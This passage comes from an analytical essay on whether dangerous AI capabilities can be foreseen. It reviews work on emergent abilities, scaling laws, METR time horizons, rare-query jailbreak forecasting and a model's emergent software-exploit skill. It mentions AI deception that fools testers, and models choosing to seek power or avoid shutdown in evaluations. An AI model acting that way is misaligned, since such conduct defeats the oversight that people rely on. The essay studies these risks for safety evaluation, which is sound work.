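They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. More than 92 per cent of those claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, which gave credit only if the model's answer matched the right one exactly or if its top choice among several options was correct. For Google's LaMDA model family, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the same tasks by how much probability the model gave to the right option. The researchers also deliberately made image-classifying networks, which improve smoothly, appear to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only for getting a whole set of images right.

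The paper's limitations section says the findings do not show that LLMs cannot have emergent abilities, only that some earlier claims appear to be mirages. Its lead author, Schaeffer, went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The article quotes Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

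The addition figures suggest that he had grounds for only part of this. On the assumptions above, GPT-3's loss per digit fell by a factor of about 11 between the versions with 13 and 175 billion parameters. A scaling law with an exponent of 0.076 would predict that average loss falls by only about 18 per cent over the same range. So even if addition improved smoothly, it improved far more steeply than the average, and somebody would have had to measure addition itself to find that out.

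### Ng's combination lock

Andrew Ng drew the safety conclusion most directly the following year, in a letter to his readers titled *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her little brother to mislead him about where she was hiding. The plan had no chance because she whispered too loudly and the boy acted badly. Ng thinks most abilities develop slowly, as deception does in children, in both people and AI. If AI ever learns to deceive deliberately, he is confident that people will notice "from far away", early enough to step in. He says the same of harmful uses of AI in general.

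To explain why abilities can look sudden, he imagines a "combination lock" test in which a model must get ten independent digits right. Its chance of opening the lock is p^10, where p is its chance of getting each digit right. The table shows how this chance changes as p rises. It also shows the chance of completing a task of 32 independent steps, the length of one simulated cyberattack used to test LLMs.

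| Success on each digit or step | Average digits right out of ten | All ten right | All 32 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% | 52% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 73% |

A tester who counts correct digits sees the model improve steadily from five to nearly ten. If the tester only checks whether the lock opens, the success rate stays near zero until the model gets about seven digits right, then rises rapidly. Ng is right that counting digits gives more warning, and his argument is a good reason for developers to measure partial success.

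But the lock stays shut until all ten digits are right. Schaeffer and colleagues treat all-or-nothing scoring as the researcher's choice, and for an arithmetic test it is. In many real tasks, though, the researcher doesn't choose what counts as success. A program that exploits a flaw in a bank's software either runs or crashes, and an attacker who completes 30 of the 32 steps may leave with nothing. In such cases the sharp curve measures the harm, and the smooth one only helps predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that the best way to score a model depends on what people care about.

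A model that gets each step of the 32-step task right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task about 3 per cent of the time, and most people who tried it would conclude that it couldn't do the job. Its successor gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and completes the task about 52 per cent of the time. On a test of single steps, the improvement is eight percentage points, which would look like ordinary progress. But the error rate fell fivefold, so a careful tester who knew the length of the task could have predicted the jump in completions.

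### When steps depend on each other

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that independence does not hold for real answers. How much this changes the calculation depends on the kind of dependence.

Errors often cluster, because a model that has misunderstood a procedure gets many steps wrong, while one that understands it may get them all right. In the extreme case, a 90 per cent average over many attempts could mean that the model gets every step right in nine attempts out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. It would then complete the task 90 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. Clustering makes the rise less sudden, but it also makes long tasks feasible much earlier than the formula implies.

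Steps also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. Suppose a model completes 31 of the steps 99.9 per cent of the time but the last one only 1 per cent of the time. Its average is nearly 97 per cent per step, from which the formula predicts a success rate of about 35 per cent. The real rate is about 1 per cent, because nearly every attempt fails at the hard step. If the next model learns that step, it can suddenly do the whole task, although the average score per step has risen by only about three points.

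Repair matters most for models that can check their work. If the 90 per cent model notices every failed step and can retry it once, its success per step rises to 99 per cent, and it completes all 32 steps about 73 per cent of the time. If it notices only half its failures, it completes them about 16 per cent of the time. In both cases, its first-try success rate on each step stays at 90 per cent. A developer could produce the same gain by letting the model run its code and read the error messages. But some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as setting off an alarm or using up the only sample.

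The basic problem remains despite these complications, which also make the timing of the jump harder to calculate. To predict the jump, a tester needs to know which steps the task has, how reliable the model is at the hardest of them, and how well it recovers from errors. A tester can easily work this out for an arithmetic problem, but may need a lot of guesswork for a crime that nobody has yet committed with an LLM.

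Deception is even harder to track by partial success. Ng could follow his children's progress at lying because he caught them. A tester can count the lies they detect, but may mistake a model's better lies for honest answers, so the count becomes less reliable as the model gets better at lying. Giving models tasks where the tester already knows the truth partly addresses this. Ng's own confidence is conditional on similar checks, namely continued monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

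Even where the measurements are good, models that improve gradually with size can still improve quickly over time. A developer who tests one model and then releases another ten times as large may skip several rows of the table between tests. Ng mentions that AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public, although it followed many years of gradual progress. He offers this as evidence that AI develops smoothly, but it also shows that a smooth trend visible to specialists can leave almost everyone else unprepared.

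### Skills learned one at a time

In the metric argument, a smooth improvement can produce an apparent jump. Michaud and colleagues explain how the reverse can happen, with jumps adding up to a smooth improvement. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first.

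The theory also assumes that the usefulness of the skills follows a power law, so that the kth most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Suppose the average loss on those predictions is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of predictions that depend on skills it lacks. That share is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, which gives the scaling law. The model gains each skill suddenly, but its average loss falls smoothly because there are many skills and the later ones matter to few predictions.

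The team built an artificial example to check that this could happen. They trained small networks on 500 tasks. In each task, the network had to say whether three particular digits in a string of a hundred zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The tasks differed only in which digits counted and how often the task came up. On each task, networks failed until they reached roughly a certain size or amount of training data, and succeeded beyond it. The average loss over all 500 tasks followed a power law.

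The same formulas show how little a rare skill affects the average loss. With an exponent of 0.083, the ten-thousandth most common skill helps with about 3.7 predictions in a million. Suppose learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 1 to 90 per cent, which cuts the loss on those predictions by 4.5. The average loss then falls by about 0.000017. If the average was 2, this is less than a thousandth of one per cent, and the developer would get the same fall from making the model 0.01 per cent larger. Nobody would notice the change on the loss curve, but a user who needed the skill would see the model's success rate rise from 1 to 90 per cent.

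It is unclear how well the theory describes real LLMs. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across models of different sizes. On some tokens it dropped all at once, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because most predictions draw on many skills. They also say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. When they tried to identify skills inside a small LLM, the frequencies fell off with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicts 1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory is accurate about the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

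If the theory is even partly right, it gives step 2 some support. In the theory, models learn skills in order of how often they are useful. Michaud and colleagues point out that someone who could estimate that frequency in the training text could, in principle, forecast when a model would learn a skill. They also explain that a model improves gradually at a task that needs skills spread widely through this order, and suddenly at a task that needs only one skill or several close together.

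This theory poses a bigger problem for the argument as a whole because it is consistent with almost all of step 1. In the theory, every ability comes from examples, and the examples determine the order in which the model gains abilities. But the model still gains each ability suddenly, and its average performance doesn't show that anything has changed.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

All-or-nothing scoring can create an apparent jump, so a real one should still appear without it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several more checks, such as comparing questions of similar difficulty, varying the prompts, removing worked examples, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. Several claims of sudden ability have passed the scoring check, but few have passed all of the checks.

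Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. Size made no difference except through its effect on loss. For the two sets of exam questions, the team also used a continuous score, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and this too stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2.

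Models with the same loss had much the same abilities, so a developer who knew the threshold could use a scaling law to predict when a model would reach it. But scores didn't improve as loss fell towards the threshold, so a tester who had only models above it would have had no trend to extrapolate. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so it won't carry over directly to another developer's model.

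A flat average score can be misleading. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped the questions in six tasks by difficulty and scored them continuously. As models grew, they got better at the easiest questions, then worse, then better again, while on the hardest questions they got worse before they improved. Averaging the two groups can cancel out these opposite movements, so models appear to make no progress just before a sudden gain. The more detailed measurements might have given some warning in these tasks.

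In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped pieces of text on which a single model's loss changed in similar ways during training. They found frequent breakthroughs on particular groups, in both artificial arithmetic and ordinary English, while the total loss stayed smooth.

The best-understood case is the ability to continue a repeated random sequence, which comes from parts of the network called induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. The models' ability to learn from their prompts, called in-context learning, improved sharply in the same period, but the total loss showed only a small bump. In-context learning, on which the whole theory of step 1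 rests, therefore seems to have arrived rather suddenly.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and they warn against overinterpreting the rest. In some controlled experiments, many induction heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp change, so a model can gain an ability suddenly without a sudden internal change. The change in ability matters more for safety, but a gradual internal change might give an earlier warning to anyone who knew where to look. So far, researchers have found nearly all such early signs after they knew how the model turned out.

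All these studies treat a given size and training recipe as if they led to one result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The probability of ending up in the successful group rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model at each size might see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

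The split remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of loss. They found it again in a real LLM with half a billion parameters, after resetting its final layers and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format, while others scored almost zero. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

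Zhao and colleagues studied small models and modest abilities because repeating the experiment with large LLMs would cost too much. For the same reason, a developer normally trains its largest model only once. If the same thing happens at that scale, a dangerous ability that is missing from the model might still appear in a second run of the same size on the same data.

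## How far specific abilities can be forecast

Step 3 is the claim that developers can foresee a dangerous ability before a model has it. An average can hide the ability, so forecasters have to study it directly. Researchers now have several methods for this, and some can forecast much further ahead than others.

### Extrapolating test scores

The obvious way to forecast an ability is to test a series of models, plot their scores against the computing power used to train them, and extend the line. This can work very well once models have begun to show the ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) credits OpenAI with predicting such scores for a model trained with a thousand times more computing power than the models used to make the forecast.

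Performance on many tests is harder to forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier research in which as little as 39 per cent of tasks improved reliably with scale. Their own experiments show that even forecasting loss, the easy case, requires care. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model with 268 million. The outcome depended on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256, although small errors still grew as they extrapolated.

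Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss have much the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which this also held across different model designs, provided the training data were the same. But these findings don't help predict abilities at a loss that no model has reached yet, and the next large model will have such a loss.

Multiple-choice tests are particularly hard to forecast, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They gave twelve such tests to five families of models and checked how closely performance on each question followed computing power. On one set of science questions, they first measured performance by the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the text of the right answer. Its correlation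 with computing power was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. That figure fell to 40 per cent when they measured the right answer's share of the probability among the listed options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives each wrong option, as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong answer 1 per cent, with most of the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model might give them 4 and 6 per cent. The right answer has become twice as likely, but the model now picks the wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that these fluctuations in the wrong options' probabilities don't cancel out over many questions. A smoother score that gives partial credit didn't solve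 the problem.

This is partly good news for step 3. The problem comes from using multiple-choice tests, and building a weapon is not a multiple-choice task. Developers can use other kinds of tests.

Researchers can also try to predict scores on a new test by reducing a large collection of scores from older tests to a few underlying "capabilities". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, applied this approach to results from a public leaderboard. The main capability it produced largely reflected model size, so a forecast based on it amounts to predicting that bigger models do better. Kearns's own method, which separates size from ability, predicted scores on new tests more accurately.

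In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose forecasting a model's uplift, which they define as people's performance on a harmful task with the model divided by their performance without it. Measuring uplift takes months of trials with volunteers, and developers update their models more often than that. The team therefore suggests using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with public benchmark scores, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores.

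This is still a proposal, and it has two weaknesses. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so the trials would use harmless stand-ins. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of an acceptable standard, that a stand-in should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave nearly three quarters unexplained. The formula also fails in the most alarming case, when a novice can do nothing alone but succeeds with the model. The uplift is then infinite, and no weighted sum of benchmark scores can predict that. The team would treat such a result as a warning in itself, but they would have to run the trial to get it.

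### Bringing an ability forward

When every model tested does no better than chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues created one by fine-tuning models, or training them further on one task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, so weaker models can show the ability. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models can show it.

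The team describes performance on a task with a line that is flat at first and then slopes upwards:

P = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

P is the model's score, L is its loss and B is roughly the score it would get by guessing. E is the loss at which the ability appears. While L is above E, the score stays at B, and once L falls below E the score rises at a rate set by A. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E according to a second formula:

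E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of data and fit both formulas to the results. They then calculate E for a very small D, about as many examples as a prompt contains. This value is their forecast of the loss at which an ordinary model will gain the ability without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formulas to partly and fully trained versions of an open model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early they could have made these forecasts, they repeated them without the results from the better small models. On a broad exam, they could still predict an ability that first appeared in a model with 4.3 times more computing power than those they kept. The figure was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, 2.3 for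 judging whether sentences are grammatical, and only 1.9 for common-sense questions.

These leads are easier to judge when converted to time. Kearns, using data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power behind language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. At that rate, a fourfold lead equals about nine months and a 1.9-fold lead equals about four. A thousandfold lead, possible only after the ability has appeared, would equal more than three and a half years. The actual notice is probably shorter, because developers also learn to get more out of the same computing power. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this efficiency grows roughly threefold a year, with a wide margin of error. Including it cuts the nine months to between five and six.

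Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model on which to test the prediction.

The method would be awkward to use on a dangerous ability, because the developer needs a test of the ability and, in the experiments so far, often a few hundred examples to train on. To forecast whether a future model could disable a power grid, somebody would have to write examples of how to do it and train a current model on them. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills, and agents are the models that most people worry about.

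### Warning signs inside the network

A model may also change internally before its behaviour changes. Induction heads let a model continue a repeated sequence. They depend on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which tracks the token immediately before each token. If the simpler component always forms first, a developer could watch for it during training.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, turned this idea into forecasts with a stated margin of error. Howe trained 30 small transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) on an artificial language, varying only their random seeds. The order in which the models formed the previous-token head predicted the order in which they gained the ability almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15 per cent of the training. The best rule based on loss predicted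 the order equally well, but its median warning was 50 steps, by which time the ability was already emerging.

Howe used half of these models to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within that window in all 15 of the others. The same window, fixed in advance, then worked for all 10 models with a wider network and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. It would have failed when the learning rate or the amount of data per step changed, because either change could more than double the gap between the warning and the ability's appearance. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning occurred. This rule held for all five new models tested.

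A good warning sign must also be absent when a model won't gain the ability. Howe trained further models that couldn't gain it, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The previous-token head gave no false alarms in these models. Howe then designed a language in which the head was useful for another reason, and there the head gave a false alarm in all ten models that couldn't develop induction. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour at the same time as the internal sign removed every false alarm in both kinds of language.

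This is an unusually strict test of a forecast, and the results are good. But one researcher produced them on one graphics card, for one ability whose precursor others had already discovered. Howe lists "frontier applicability" among the things the paper does not establish. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that matter for safety, and a company that trains its largest model only once has no failed copies on which to test an alarm.

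Even if the proportional rule held for large models, it would give little warning. An ability due to emerge on day 60 of training would trigger the alarm around day 50, leaving the developer about ten days to decide whether to pause the run.

### The worst query among millions

The forecasts so far concern whether a model will have an ability, but a developer also needs to know whether a model with dangerous knowledge will reveal it to users. Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day.

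The average result of such a test can be very misleading. Suppose one query in 100,000 gets a model to give dangerous instructions half the time, and the others never do. The average success rate is then one in 200,000. A test of 1,000 queries will include no such query 99 per cent of the time, and the developer will see a perfect record. But a million queries from users will include about ten that can work, and anyone who finds one can send it again.

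*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a small test in which no query elicits a harmful answer. A refusal looks the same whether the model had a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-billion chance of answering. The researchers measure that chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers to the same query or by directly calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.

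They then look only at the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many kinds of data, the highest values follow a regular pattern as the sample grows. If p(n) is the elicitation probability of the worst query to expect among n queries, the pattern is

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants that the researchers fit to the ten worst queries. This is a power law, like the ones for loss, but n is now a number of queries instead of the size of a model. The table works through an invented case in which −ln p halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

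| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query works | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 0.00001% | test |
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | test |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | forecast |

This model would probably give no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each. The forecast is that someone who tries 100,000 queries will find one that produces a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

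Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Claude, the model family made by Anthropic, where most of them worked. A model trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the combinations they tried. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

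A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and 14 per cent of the forecasts in the better case missed by more than that. But the usual alternative is to report that nothing went wrong in testing, which gives no estimate.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can express the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases about whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The team also forecast how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently in practice.

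A more serious limit is how far the forecasts must extrapolate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries as were tested, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The paper also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers. That assumption can fail because attackers read about each other's successes and change their approach, and Jones and colleagues did not test for this. They suggest repeating the forecast with real queries while the model is in use, so that a developer can estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk.

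### Time horizons and the end of the ruler

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has produced the best-known trend in what models can do. It measures a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that an AI agent will complete at a given success rate. For example, METR expects a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

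Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR times people doing each task and has the model attempt it about eight times. It then fits an S-shaped curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task's length rises. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The same curve also gives an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. Bengio and colleagues report that the best models in 2025 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two and a half hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 20 to 30 minutes.

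*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of around 110 minutes. Growth seemed to speed up in 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time may have fallen to four months.

We can now check these trends. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Eleven months later, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at at least 16 hours. Doubling every seven months from o3's horizon would have given about five and a half hours, and doubling every four months about twelve. The comparison is rough, partly because METR had revised its set of tasks between the two evaluations, but even the faster trend seems to have been too slow.

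The revision changed the estimates for individual models little. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, and most of the results were within the earlier margins of error. The growth rate is much less certain. On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, that rate multiplies the horizon by about 17, while a doubling every seven months multiplies it by 3.3. Both rates come from careful work on largely the same models, and they differ mainly in how far back the trend begins. A company planning its safeguards a year ahead would prepare for very different capabilities depending on which rate it used.

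METR now considers any measurement of a model's time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so to estimate it, the model must fail enough of the tasks. METR's original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest ones, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and the curve would fit about equally well. Longer tasks would fix this, but METR also needs to time experts doing them, which takes a month for a month-long project.

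Mathematics tests have also become too easy for the best models. Bengio and colleagues describe FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, on which the best models scored under 2 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored about 25 per cent. Epoch AI added a tier of harder problems in July 2025, when the best model could solve about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version of that tier. The tier went from almost too hard to too easy to be of much use in 14 months, which left forecasters little time to observe a trend in mathematical ability.

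The time horizon is also a narrower measure than its fame suggests, because all METR's original tasks involved software or research. METR warns that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. A rising horizon is good evidence that models can work for longer without help, but it doesn't show whether a particular model can grow a virus or will manage the one difficult step in an attack.

### What experts expected

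People can also forecast abilities by judgement, using everything they know instead of one curve. Bengio and colleagues use a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records. The experts expect that by the end of 2030 AI will use 7.4 per cent of US electricity and self-driving vehicles will still be in limited use. These predictions are about the spread of AI more than its abilities, and nobody can check them yet.

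Experts seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would gain new abilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The University of Bath's 2024 forecast that LLMs were unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills erred in the same direction. A few misses don't prove that experts will always err this way. But underestimating progress is the worse error for step 3, because people who expect an ability in 2030 won't have safeguards ready if it arrives in 2027.

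Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, state that researchers "cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have certain capabilities". They treat scaling laws as patterns that have held so far but are not guaranteed to hold beyond the model sizes and amounts of data already tried. They also present four OECD scenarios for 2030 and consider all of them plausible. These range from progress stalling, with models remaining much as they are, to models matching or surpassing people at cognitive work.

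In the third scenario, rapid progress continues and models complete many professional tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours). If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a month in early 2028 by doubling every seven months, or in spring 2027 by doubling every four. METR's measure requires only a 50 per cent success rate, mostly on tidy software tasks, so the scenario requires more than a one-month horizon. Still, a forecaster who extended the trend would expect something like it well before 2030, while one who gave weight to shortages of data or money might expect it much later or not at all. Because the range is so wide, Bengio and colleagues recommend preparing for several outcomes at once.

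### Abilities that nobody has named

Before using any of these methods, somebody has to choose an ability to forecast. Snell and colleagues needed a test and examples to train on, Howe needed a known precursor, and Jones and colleagues needed a list of substances. If nobody has chosen an ability, a model can gain it gradually and predictably without anyone noticing, as happened when players discovered what the model behind AI Dungeon would talk about.

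Companies already test for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which cover much of what specialists fear. A defender of step 3 can therefore reply that the worst dangers are already on the list, and this is a reasonable answer to vague talk of unknown dangers. But a forecast has to track an ability much more specific than these categories. "Cyberattack" includes finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it, moving through a network unnoticed and talking an employee into opening a file. A model can improve quickly at one of these while the developer is plotting its progress at another.

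Even a well-chosen test can leave the danger unclear. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers poorly understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world performance, so even a perfect forecast of a score would leave the consequences highly uncertain. In their example, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on a programming benchmark may or may not be able to build working software.

For abilities that nobody has named yet, the most useful forecast may be a general one. If a model's time horizon is about to double, a developer doesn't know which new abilities will come with it, but has good reason to expect some and to search more widely before release. Testers can then try tasks that nobody has tried before, and they will find some new abilities. The model already has these abilities by then, so the developer's only notice is the time between discovery and release.

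## Dangerous abilities that arrive with general skill

Step 3 should be easiest to defend for dangers that people already look for. AI companies test whether their models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and researchers have documented these two dangerous capabilities better than any others. If developers can't foresee these, they are unlikely to foresee one that nobody has identified.

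Programming and laboratory planning are dual-use skills, meaning that they can serve harmless or harmful ends. To debug someone else's program, a programmer reads the code, guesses where it will go wrong and runs it to check. Somebody trying to break into the program starts the same way. Laboratory planning similarly overlaps with weapon-making. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September calls biology and cybersecurity "high-risk, dual-use domains".

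Dual use could make a dangerous ability easier to forecast, because an ability that depends on general skill should grow with that skill, which developers measure all the time. It could also make the forecast harder, because a company that improves its model's programming can improve its hacking without deciding to, so nobody at the company has a particular reason to expect the change on a particular date.

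### An ability that Anthropic did not set out to teach

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme that gave the model to selected companies for defensive work, also attributes the skill to the model's coding and reasoning abilities.

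The change was abrupt. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at identifying and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser (since repaired) into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The ability was "emergent" in both of the senses that people in the debate tend to confuse, because nobody had trained the model for it directly and the previous model almost completely lacked it.

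There had been some warning, because Opus 4.6 had already found 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them real. Anyone who divided an attack into finding a flaw and exploiting it could have seen that the model was already capable of the first step. But its success rate at exploiting flaws was close to zero, so nobody could predict from the scores when that ability would arrive.

Anthropic's account of the training deserves some caution. Outsiders can't check it without seeing the training data, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out a good deal of security material among the ordinary code. The company also sells its models and gains from a reputation for building powerful ones. The results are better supported. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports on flaws and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Many of the flaws were previously unknown, so the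 model can't simply have memorised them.

If Anthropic is right, the case fits step 1 rather well, because examples of ordinary programming were enough to produce an ability that the company considered too dangerous for general release. But step 1 was supposed to lead to foresight, and the people who chose the examples described the ability as weak a month before they announced a model that had it.

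### The UK institute's cyber measurements

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, and its results don't rely on Anthropic's own claims. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses time horizons, as METR does, but only on tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in isolated test systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at a required success rate of 80 per cent, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

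In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A tenfold increase in the time horizon would take about 27 months at the November rate and about 16 at the February rate, a difference of almost a year.

AISI then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models substantially exceeded both trends. A single odd result in the February estimate doesn't explain the gap, because leaving out any one earlier model moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

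Nobody can say exactly how far above, because the test was nearly too easy to measure the models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

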